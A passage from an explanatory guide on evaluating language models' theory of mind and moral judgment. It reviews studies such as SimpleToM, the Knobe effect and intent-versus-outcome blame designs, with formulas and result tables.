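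The models then attributed more consciousness, sentience and agency to themselves and rated the minds of chatbots about 2.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. The 4.2-point drop was close to significant (p = 0.063), so a small loss remains possible.

Kim and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare directions in Llama-3-8B's activations before and after instruction tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Tuning lowered the similarity between "safety" and attributing minds to things by 0.167, but changed the similarity between "safety" and theory of mind by only 0.001. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that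 theory of mind stays largely intact when self-attributed consciousness changes.

So a model that denies having a mind may be able to track Grace's beliefs just as well as one that claims to be conscious. Safety training may affect moral judgment in another way, because Kim and colleagues found that the safety-trained models attributed less of a mind to animals than people did.

### How far the mechanisms generalize

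Researchers have found lookbacks in models from two families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They have found the value slot and routers in three families, so neither mechanism is likely to be peculiar to one model. But patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not provide for their closed models. Steele and colleagues could show that GPT-4o answered their basic questions without error, but not whether it used a router.

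The mechanisms may not be specific to minds, either. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele's team reports that models use the same mechanisms for counterfactual, fictional and past situations, and for what a picture shows. Bloom and German's photograph task raised a similar doubt about children. A general way to separate facts from alternative versions of them would be useful for theory of mind, but it would not be a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Anyone who thinks computation-matching requires such a theory would need further evidence.

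There is less evidence about nested beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that second-order beliefs use the same value slot as first-order beliefs in one model and have their own router in another. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) describes a way to extend this work to two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The method sorts higher-order questions by whether a shortcut, such as giving the innermost character's belief, would produce the right answer. Without this sorting, researchers might find how a model carries out the shortcut and mistake it for belief tracking.

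All these studies used short stories, and the main patching experiments used stories that say outright who saw or believes what. Those experiments therefore don't test harder inferences, such as what someone knows after looking into a clear container. A working router would not help a model that had inferred the wrong belief.

In these studies, researchers also asked the models what a character believes or does, but never how wrong an action was. Researchers can train similar probes for motives or dimensions of blame, but they would again have to change the activations to find out whether the model's moral judgment depends on what the probes detect.

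## Checking whether the model uses the belief it identifies

A model may represent what Grace believes and still not use it when judging her. Psychologists distinguish *explicit theory of mind* from *applied theory of mind*. The first is correctly stating what a character knows, believes or intends when asked, and the second is using that mental state to predict or judge what the character does, without being told to consider it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested both on the same stories.

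### Three questions about moldy chips

In one of the stories, some of the chips in a can of Pringles are moldy. Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf and heads for the checkout. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are moldy? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
3. She pays for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

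The first question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. Only the first mentions what Mary knows, so the model has to consider her knowledge unprompted to answer the others. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so to work out that Mary doesn't know about the mold, the model has to realize that people can't see into a Pringles can.

There are 1,147 stories, covering ten kinds of hidden information:

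| What the character cannot know | Example | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in food from a shop | spoiled milk in a carton | 168 |
| What is in a container with a brand label | yogurt in a KFC bag | 164 |
| What is in someone's bag or case | a new toy in a school bag | 142 |
| Whether a product's label is true | ordinary fruit sold as "organic" | 139 |
| The drawbacks of a health product | unreported side effects of a drug | 130 |
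| What a business does behind the scenes | a restaurant reuses a dirty wok | 119 |
| A flaw in second-hand goods | a fridge that is sometimes very loud | 99 |
| Wrongdoing that happens elsewhere | cheating in an exam on another floor | 87 |
| What is in a locked device or account | an unpaid utility bill | 62 |
| Something under a person's clothes | a scar on the stomach | 37 |

Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and three crowdworkers checked each one. The workers first had to pass a qualifying test, and only 19 of the 100 who tried it did. They checked that the hidden fact was unusual, that the character was unlikely to notice it, and that one action was likely only if she did not know the fact and the other only if she did. Gu and colleagues kept only the stories that all three workers accepted on every point. But they did not ask the workers whether the action was reasonable,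 so this filtering doesn't confirm the answer to the third question.

### Results for 21 models

The table shows nine of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
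| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The last four models in the table are reasoning models, and they judged better than the others. Newer models were not always better, since o1 did much worse than o1-preview on both applied questions. Setting o1 to reason for longer raised its judgment score by less than a point. GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, so the results may not hold for frontier models in 2026.

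Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, a study of how much of this gap models can recover with help, define it as:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 25.4% on the two applied questions, so its gap is 93.5 − 25.4, or about 68 points. GPT-5's gap is about 46 points. A model can have a small gap because it does badly on all three questions, as GPT-3.5 did. Its gap is only 18 points, smaller than o1-preview's 24. Testers should therefore report both accuracies as well as the gap.

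Scores can also vary with the setup. Gu and colleagues measured 54.6% on judgment for Llama-3.1-8B, while Saxena and colleagues later measured 26.2% with the same model and stories.

In at least 78% of the stories, or roughly 900 or more, Qwen-2.5-14B answered both that the character did not know the hidden fact and that her action was unreasonable. The model was right about awareness in 93.5% of the stories and wrong about judgment in 84.5%, so the two groups must overlap in at least 78% of them (93.5 + 84.5 − 100). If the two percentages had added up to 100 or less, the right and wrong answers could have come from entirely different stories, and the averages alone would not show that the model contradicted itself.

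### Why so many scores are below chance

A model that guessed on 1,147 two-option questions would usually score between 47% and 53%. Fifteen of the 21 models scored below that range on judgment. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 15.5%, so its errors were systematic. Llama-3.1-405B and Claude-3-Opus, which were among the best at awareness, had the two lowest judgment scores, at about 10%. Four smaller models scored close to 50%, probably because they were guessing.

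One explanation is that the models judge Mary using information from the story that she doesn't have. The story says the chips are moldy, and it would be unreasonable to buy chips you know are moldy. GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story fits this explanation. In that story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, the neighbor's main concern would be safety, and predicted that he would call animal control instead of offering to help. Yet when asked directly, it had correctly answered that he did not know about the snake.

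But if a model assumed that Mary knew about the mold, it should also predict that she would report it. Llama-3.1-405B predicted the right action in 58.2% of the stories and judged it correctly in only 10.0%, so in at least 48% of the stories it predicted what the character would do and then called that action unreasonable. Gu and colleagues found that in the stories about health products, models tended to predict correctly that people would buy the product but then judged the purchase unreasonable. In one of these stories, a sports therapist praises a cream to an athlete without mentioning that it contains a banned substance.

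Those models may have used the character's ignorance to predict her action but not to judge it. Or they may have predicted her action correctly without using her ignorance, since buying a cream is an obvious thing to do after someone has praised it.

Because there is no true-belief control, the results could have a simpler explanation. The character is unaware in every story, and the intended judgment is always that her action is reasonable. A model that always chose the negative answer would score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgment without using any information about her beliefs. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on awareness, compared with 62.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version, which would be surprising if the score measured only understanding.

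Gu and colleagues left out true beliefs because a model could answer questions about them correctly from the facts alone. Pairing each false-belief story with a true-belief version would solve that problem. In Mary's case, a shop assistant would tell her about the mold and she would buy the chips anyway. A model that uses her belief should call the purchase reasonable in the original story and unreasonable in this version. A model that judges by the facts, or that calls everything unreasonable, would give the same answer to both.

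### Whether "reasonable" is ambiguous

Buying moldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows but not given the facts, and the question can be read either way. To see how people understand it, Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions about 50 of the stories. People did well on all three, and their accuracy fell much less from the awareness question to the judgment question than the models' did. This suggests that most people take "reasonable" to mean reasonable given what the character knew, although 50 judgments are a small sample.

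The researchers also tried other wordings with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. In some, they asked whether it was "wrong" of the character to act as she did, and in others they offered "irresponsible" as an answer. None of the three models scored above 30% with any wording, so the word "reasonable" cannot fully explain the low scores.

Another weakness, however, is that several of these versions hinted that Mary knew about the mold. They said she "chose" to pay for the chips and not to report the mold, and people can only choose not to report something they know about. People may simply be better than models at ignoring this hint.

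Some stories may also be less clear than Mary's. In one, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The model has to judge whether the coworker can reasonably expect William to accept enthusiastically. Claude-3.5-Sonnet replied that this was unreasonable, whether or not the coworker knew about the bite, because William might have other reasons to decline. This answer is arguably sensible, but the researchers count it as wrong.

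### Hints that close the gap

Gu and colleagues also tested whether hints could help the same three models. One type was an instruction to consider everyone's mental state, placed in the system prompt, the text that sets how a model should behave. Another reminded the model of its answer about awareness. The table gives accuracy on behavior, then on judgment.

| Hint | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
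|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Consider mental states | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| Consider mental states and who is aware of what | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of its answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Think step by step about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
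| The last two together | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

A general instruction to consider mental states made little difference. Reminding a model of its own answer about the person's mental state greatly improved its predictions, but GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still misjudged most of the actions. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet all exceeded 90% on both prediction and judgment only when they were reminded and also reasoned about who was aware of what. Telling Claude-3.5-Sonnet that it was a lawyer raised its judgment score only from 24.9% to 32.0%.

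Gu and colleagues take the high scores in the last row as evidence that the stories are sound, and the need for such specific hints as a sign that the models are fragile. Both inferences seem right for the predictions. But the missing control is again a problem for the judgments, because a hint that made a model excuse everyone would raise its score as much as one that made it consider what each character knew.

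People who ask a model for a moral opinion are unlikely to give it these hints. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI judge in the case of Alice, whose husband dies after eating contaminated supermarket carrots that she packed in his lunch. If the judge failed to consider that she didn't know about the contamination, it could convict her of killing him.

### Predicting an opponent without beating them

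Games can test the same distinction without asking whether anything is reasonable. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it *functional* theory of mind. They measure the second by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not playing the best response:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best response would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the player actually earns.

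In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so that player's regret is 1 point per round.

LLaMA-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05 points per round, but its actual regret was 0.97, almost as bad as playing at random. A simple program that learned by trial and error had a regret of 0.08.

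Better predictions would not have solved this problem. In a later experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3-70B the opponent's next move and the payoffs, and its regret was still 0.24. They think the model had trouble reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds, a difficulty that has little to do with theory of mind.

A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, although it predicted just 63.7% of the moves. It did much worse, with a regret of 0.91, against an opponent that responded to its previous moves. Success in such a game is weak evidence of belief tracking, because the trial-and-error program succeeded without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by results.

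*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on household tasks in a simulated home. Each model has private information and can send only a few messages, so it has to work out what its partners still need to know. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts but correctly answered 44.2% of questions about what the others knew. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini-Pro scored higher on the tasks (39.2%) than on the questions (27.5%). The gap on the hard tasks may be partly due to how the researchers made them. An AI agent wrote them mostly from examples that models such as GPT-5.4 had already failed.

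### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game in which the best move depends on what a player knows. The model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. All four watch objects go in and out of containers, but they miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. One player must then name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what is in the container, tell another player what is in it, or pass. Asking or telling carries a half-point penalty, and passing carries none.

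Suppose B sees C put an orange in the bag, and then both leave. B will have to name what is in the bag. B already knows, so the model should pass rather than tell B. If someone swapped the orange for a ball after B left, the model should tell B. In another task, the model leaves the room while others stay. It then has to infer that its information may be out of date and ask B.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on 26 scenarios, balanced so that always making the same plausible move would score 50%. The people did well on every task. Many models did badly unless they could reason first. In the orange example, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it had to answer immediately, but passed when it could reason first.

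Ackerman ran two further experiments to find the cause. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, the models read the original story and answered a question about what a player knew or believed. The table shows average scores for a group of more capable models answering without reasoning. The first two columns cover seven models, and the last covers six.

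| Task | Choosing a move | Choosing a move from the list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Teammate's true or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The scores from the list show that these models understood the rules and could use information about a player's beliefs. The second-to-last row uses the same scenarios for the explicit and applied tests, and shows a gap of only about six points. The gap in the last row is much larger, but the two tests there aren't directly comparable. The models answered questions only about false beliefs, but they also had to choose moves when B's belief was true, and then they often chose wrongly by telling B something B already believed.

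Ackerman concludes that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task without reasoning. This is too strong, because GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge.

The models were worst at recognizing their own ignorance, even when asked directly. They treated what they had last seen as still true, much as a model that condemns Mary may treat her as knowing what it has read. GPT-4o Mini made a similar mistake about other players. When asked what B falsely believed was in a container, it was right only 16% of the time, and every wrong answer named the actual contents.

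The list did not consistently help the seven weakest models. On true and false beliefs, they averaged 42.9% with the story and 50.2% with the list, so they had trouble choosing the right move even when told what B believed. If a model condemns Grace for the accident, a tester can similarly use SCALPEL's method and add a sentence stating that she thought the powder was sugar. If the verdict becomes more lenient, the model probably hadn't inferred her belief or hadn't taken it into account unprompted. If it doesn't, the model may be unable to use the belief, or it may have used it and still blamed her for not checking the jar.

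## Measuring how far moral verdicts follow intention

Adding a sentence about Grace's belief shows whether that sentence changes one verdict. To measure how strongly a model's verdicts follow intention in general, a tester needs all four combinations of belief and outcome, and many other stories.

### Writing the four versions

Suppose Tomas lends his neighbor Ana a ladder. The repair shop has labeled it either safe or cracked at one rung, and Tomas believes the label. The rung is actually either sound or cracked, so Ana either climbs down safely or falls and breaks her wrist. The four versions should otherwise be identical.

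Tomas could lend Ana a ladder he believes is cracked without wanting her to fall, because he doesn't care what happens. To measure intention and not just foreknowledge, the tester should also state whether Tomas wants Ana to get her gutters cleaned or to get hurt. The intent effect will then combine belief and desire, which Cushman varied separately.

Accidents are the hardest version to write. *They should have known better*, a study of how people judge accidents, reports that participants often assume negligence when a story doesn't mention how careful the person was, and concludes that researchers have often overestimated the effect of outcomes as a result. The tester should therefore describe the same precautions in every version, such as Tomas looking at the rungs.

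Whether an act counts as careful also depends on what others do. In one experiment, people judged someone who skipped a precaution far more harshly if 90% of others took it than if only 10% did. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated the experiment with language models and found that, like people, they gave more weight to common practice than to whether the precaution was worth its cost.

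Tone alone can affect a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models blamed the narrator more when the researchers added self-critical language, while self-justifying language tended to backfire. If Tomas "admits" lending the ladder in one version and "mentions" it in another, the verb could account for part of the difference in verdicts.

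The harm in a story should not be so severe that it hides other effects. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had 80 people rate how bad the harms in their stories were and how good the benefits. They then used only the mild ones, because they had found earlier that severe harm can have this effect.

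### Asking the questions

The tester should ask about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment in separate sessions, since one answer can influence the next, as it did for the children in the Boston museum. Outcomes barely affect people's judgments of wrongness but clearly affect their judgments of blame and punishment. If outcomes affect a model's answers to all four questions equally, the model may not be distinguishing between them.

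Some newer studies of models separate such questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses different tasks for responsibility and blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) looks at patients whose own behavior harms their health. Models and people did not differ significantly on whether the patients were responsible for the behavior. But on the question closest to whether a patient deserves to lose treatment, models without reasoning attributed notably less responsibility than people did.

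Each version also needs its own session, because a model shown both the accident and the safe outcome can compare them. For each version, the tester should vary the format and repeat the question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used three phrasings, two answer orders and ten repetitions, which gave 60 answers per scenario.

Repeating the same questions cannot replace testing a variety of stories. If the intent effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across 25 stories, the standard error of the average is 1/√25, or 0.2 points. Asking each question a thousand times would measure the effect in those stories very precisely, but it would not make the average a better guide to how the model judges other stories.

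### Calculating the two effects

On a blame scale, where higher numbers mean more blame, the formulas are:

intent effect = ½[(attempted − neutral) + (intended − accidental)]

outcome effect = ½[(accidental − neutral) + (intended − attempted)]

The table applies them to four invented models that rate blame from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme). Model A weighs both intention and outcome. Model B ignores belief, and model C ignores outcomes. Model D only counts alarming statements, one if the tag marks the rung as cracked and another if the rung is cracked.

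| Version | A: weighs both | B: ignores belief | C: ignores outcomes | D: counts alarming statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accidental harm | 3.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Attempted harm | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Intended harm | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **Intent effect** | **3.75** | **0** | **5.0** | **2.5** |
| **Outcome effect** | **1.25** | **5.0** | **0** | **2.5** |

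For model A, the intent effect is ½[(5.5 − 1.5) + (6.5 − 3.0)] = 3.75, and the outcome effect is ½[(3.0 − 1.5) + (6.5 − 5.5)] = 1.25.

All four models give the same ratings to the neutral act and the intended harm, so a test with only those two versions could not distinguish them. Model D has a sizable intent effect even though its ratings aren't based on what Tomas thinks. Its equal ratings for the attempt and the accident reveal this. In general, the rating of the attempt minus the rating of the accident equals the intent effect minus the outcome effect (for model A, 5.5 − 3.0 = 3.75 − 1.25). That difference shows which effect is larger, but measuring either one requires all four versions.

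A model could also match model A's numbers through a shortcut, such as responding to the word "accidentally".

### Outcome effects in GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, collecting 100 responses per model for most experiments. Two of the experiments, which Kneer and Skoczeń had designed for people, varied only the outcome, so they can measure the effect of outcome but not of intent.

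In one experiment, the model estimated how likely a bad outcome was before learning what happened. After learning that the outcome was either neutral or bad, it rated that probability again, along with the character's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. It also rated how much reason the character had to expect the bad outcome (the "subjective probability"). In the other experiment, the model skipped the early estimates and judged both outcomes side by side.

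Almeida and colleagues measured the effects with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. People's largest effect in the first experiment was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, every effect was between 1.43 and 5.97. These are the figures for Claude 2.1:

| Judgment | One outcome per session | Both outcomes side by side |
|---|---|---|
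| Subjective probability | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Seeing both outcomes made Claude 2.1 more consistent about how careless the character was but less consistent about blame and punishment. The split was clearer in GPT-4, whose ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between outcomes, though it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. For Llama 2, most effects of the outcome grew. A tester who compares a model with published human results therefore has to present the outcomes as the human study did.

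Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that people assign more blame for severe harms partly because they infer greater negligence. Asking a model separately about probability and negligence can help show whether its outcome effect could have the same source. GPT-4's blame ratings in the side-by-side experiment suggest that inferred negligence did not fully explain its outcome effect.

The values of d exaggerate how much more the models' ratings differed between outcomes than people's did, because d divides the difference in points by the standard deviation, which was smaller for the models. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so the same difference in points would give the models a d nearly twice as large. That alone probably cannot explain the gap between a d of 0.83 for people and 5.97 for the models, so the models do seem to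 have been more sensitive to outcomes.

When asked whether an executive had intentionally harmed the environment, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro said yes every time, compared with 82% of people in the original study. Almeida and colleagues call this lack of variation the "correct answer" effect, a term from earlier work on GPT-3. A hundred replies from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people answering once, so a significance test that treats them as independent people will make tiny differences look decisive.

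Testers should report the intent and outcome effects in scale points. If the developer makes token probabilities available, testers can also calculate an expected rating by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results. A model with a 70% probability of answering 5 and a 30% probability of answering 6 has an expected rating of 5.3, although at the lowest temperature it would answer 5 every time.

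Almeida's team studied outcomes, but *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, offers some early evidence about stated intentions. It reports that the models sometimes called an immoral act moral when its description said it was unintentional. The benchmark counts this as an error, and for some acts it may be one. But people also judge accidents less harshly, so training a model to score higher could make its verdicts depend less on intention.

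### Refusals and familiar stories

Out of 100 attempts at the first outcome experiment, GPT-4 gave 99 usable responses, Claude 2.1 gave 77, Llama 2 gave 54 and Gemini Pro gave 28. Gemini Pro was the only model whose ratings of negligence, blame and punishment did not differ significantly between outcomes. Because it gave so few usable responses, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that outcomes had no effect on its ratings.

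Missing answers distort the results most when they are concentrated in one version or topic. In an experiment on consent, for example, Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers about sex. Suppose model A would rate half of the intended harms 6 and half 7, but refuses to rate the latter. The average for intended harm falls from 6.5 to 6.0, which lowers the intent effect from 3.75 to 3.5 and the outcome effect from 1.25 to 1.0, even though the model's judgments have not changed.

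A tester should report refusals for each version of a story and calculate the effects only from stories with valid answers to all four versions. That keeps the comparison fair, but if the model mostly refuses to judge serious harms, the result will apply only to milder ones. Sauter and Schirmer sorted free-form replies by first searching them for a recognizable answer, then using a language model to classify the rest.

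Published stories pose a different problem, because a model may have been trained on both the story and the paper that reports how people judged it. The story about Grace and the poison is an obvious example. Such training doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings will match people's, however. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.96 on stories about deception from a paper that was still forthcoming, but at only 0.68 on stories about causation from a 2017 paper. Claude 2.1's correlation on the 2017 stories was about zero.

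As with false-belief tests, the tester should compare a model's ratings of published and new stories, and have people rate both sets. If the model's intent effect is 3 points on the published stories and 1 point on the new ones, while the effect in people is similar on both, the model may be reproducing judgments it has read.

### Agreement can hide different weights

Researchers often compare a model with people by correlating their average ratings. This can be misleading. If people's ratings matched those of model A, model C would have a correlation of 0.95 with them even though outcomes don't affect its ratings. Model D, which only counts alarming statements, would have a correlation of 0.89. Only model B, at 0.32, would look clearly different from people.

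In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in stories from 24 cognitive-science papers, using 144 stories about what caused an event and 62 about whether an action was permissible. Two experts marked factors in each story, such as whether a harm was avoidable, and 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about each story. The team counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and sorted the models' answers in a similar way.

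GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the moral stories, more than any other model. Since 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, a rule that called every story ambiguous would have agreed with people on 47%. GPT-4 did better on the stories where most people gave the same answer. Given one of these that people called permissible and one that they did not, it would rate the first as more permissible about 74% of the time.

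To find out what lay behind these totals, Nie and colleagues calculated the *average marginal component effect* of each factor:

effect of a factor = average P(yes) with the factor − average P(yes) without it

Here P(yes) is the probability of answering that the action is permissible. The measure is a difference in averages, like the intent effect, and it showed that models with similar overall agreement had different priorities. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude-v1 agreed with people on 37% to 42% of the moral stories, but only GPT-4 and ChatGPT shared people's reluctance to permit harm that requires personal force, such as pushing someone. People were also more tolerant of harm as a side effect than as a means, a tendency that no model clearly shared.

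Nie and colleagues also asked for explanations of ten moral stories on which models had disagreed with people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT got the facts right in all ten. The researchers concluded that larger models weighed the facts differently from people, often by applying one principle whatever the circumstances. The explanations are some evidence that the models had not misread the stories, though such explanations can be unreliable.

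Unlike the four-version design, *MoCa* used stories from different experiments. Those with avoidable harm might therefore also differ from the others in severity, length or topic, which could bias its estimates. Fränken and colleagues instead generated a set in which every scenario appears in all eight combinations of three factors: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, avoidable or inevitable, and caused by action or omission. GPT-4 filled in the details of 50 scenarios, making 400 items. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park that residents then cannot use for a while.

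For ten of the scenarios, 100 people rated whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Each item received 20 ratings. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered the same questions. People and both models judged harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. Avoidability affected people's permissibility ratings more than twice as much as whether the harm was a means.

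*MoCa* found no clear preference about means and side effects in any model, including GPT-4. Fränken's team probably got a different result partly because they compared versions of the same scenario, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Their evidence covers only ten scenarios, though, and GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote them.

In both models, higher ratings of intention correlated with lower ratings of permissibility, but more weakly than in people. The two models agreed more about permissibility (a correlation of 0.63) than about intention (0.30), so they could reach similar verdicts on an agent while disagreeing about what she intended.

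### What newer studies cover

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They changed the context by stating the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Most shifts toward breaking the rule were between 5 and 15 percentage points. The stated benefit had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people, however, the change to family had the largest effect, at 12 points, and the stated benefit had the smallest, at 8.

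Agreement on the original dilemmas did not predict whether a model would respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, compared with 35% for OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. But when the researchers made the suffering vivid, OpenHermes's shifts across the dilemmas correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than GPT-4o mini's did (0.50). The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Testers still have good reason to measure the intent effect directly rather than infer it from agreement on unaltered stories.

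*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses stories closer to the ladder accident. Its tests have models judge blame and punishment separately in cases of negligence, such as traffic accidents. When the researchers steered models' activations toward anger, models with reasoning on tended to assign more blame and punishment, as angry people do. With reasoning off, the shift shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. A tester should therefore record the reasoning setting, and ideally calculate both effects with reasoning on and off.

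None of these newer studies crosses intention with outcome, so they can't be used to estimate the two effects for a current model. The lack of evidence on failed attempts is the larger gap. A negligent driver doesn't intend harm, so a model could judge negligence much as people do and still excuse someone who knowingly lends a cracked ladder to a neighbor who happens not to fall.

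## Checking which motives and intentions the model attributes

A model can give intention its proper weight and still judge badly because it has misread the intention. The four-version design cannot detect this error when its stories state what the agent believes and wants, so the tester also needs a story that leaves the motive open. Suppose Tomas has recently quarreled with Ana, knows the rung is cracked, and lends her the ladder without warning her. He may want her to fall, he may not care, or he may assume she will notice the crack. The tester asks the model what Tomas wanted, in a separate session from any question about blame, and compares its answers with people's.

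### Harmful and helpful side effects

People's judgments of intention depend partly on whether the result is good or bad. In a story that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, a vice president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he only wants the profit and doesn't care about the environment. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. A second version is the same except that the program helps the environment. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but far fewer say that he helped it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent in both versions. This asymmetry, known as the Knobe effect, is large, with a Cohen's d of 1.45 in the original study and 1.75 in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments with thousands of participants.

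Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave each version to GPT-3.5 520 times. They analyzed its ratings of how much blame or praise the chairman deserved on a seven-point scale. GPT-3.5 chose the most blame every time for the harm and the most praise 99.2% of the time for the help. Among people, 49% chose the most blame and about 1% the most praise. They named GPT-3.5's near-uniform answering the "correct answer" effect, mentioned earlier.

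Park and colleagues then listed the options in reverse order. GPT-3.5 still chose the most blame 94% of the time, but 96% of its answers about praise switched to "no praise". For praise, it had usually picked the last option in both orders. The experiment reveals little about what intentions GPT-3.5 attributed to the chairman, because its answers about praise depended on the order of the options and it wasn't asked whether he acted intentionally.

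### The asymmetry grows with fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did ask about intention. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally, and gave 283 ratings per scenario. The measure of the Knobe effect is a simple difference:

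gap = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful ones

The researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, a form of post-training.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
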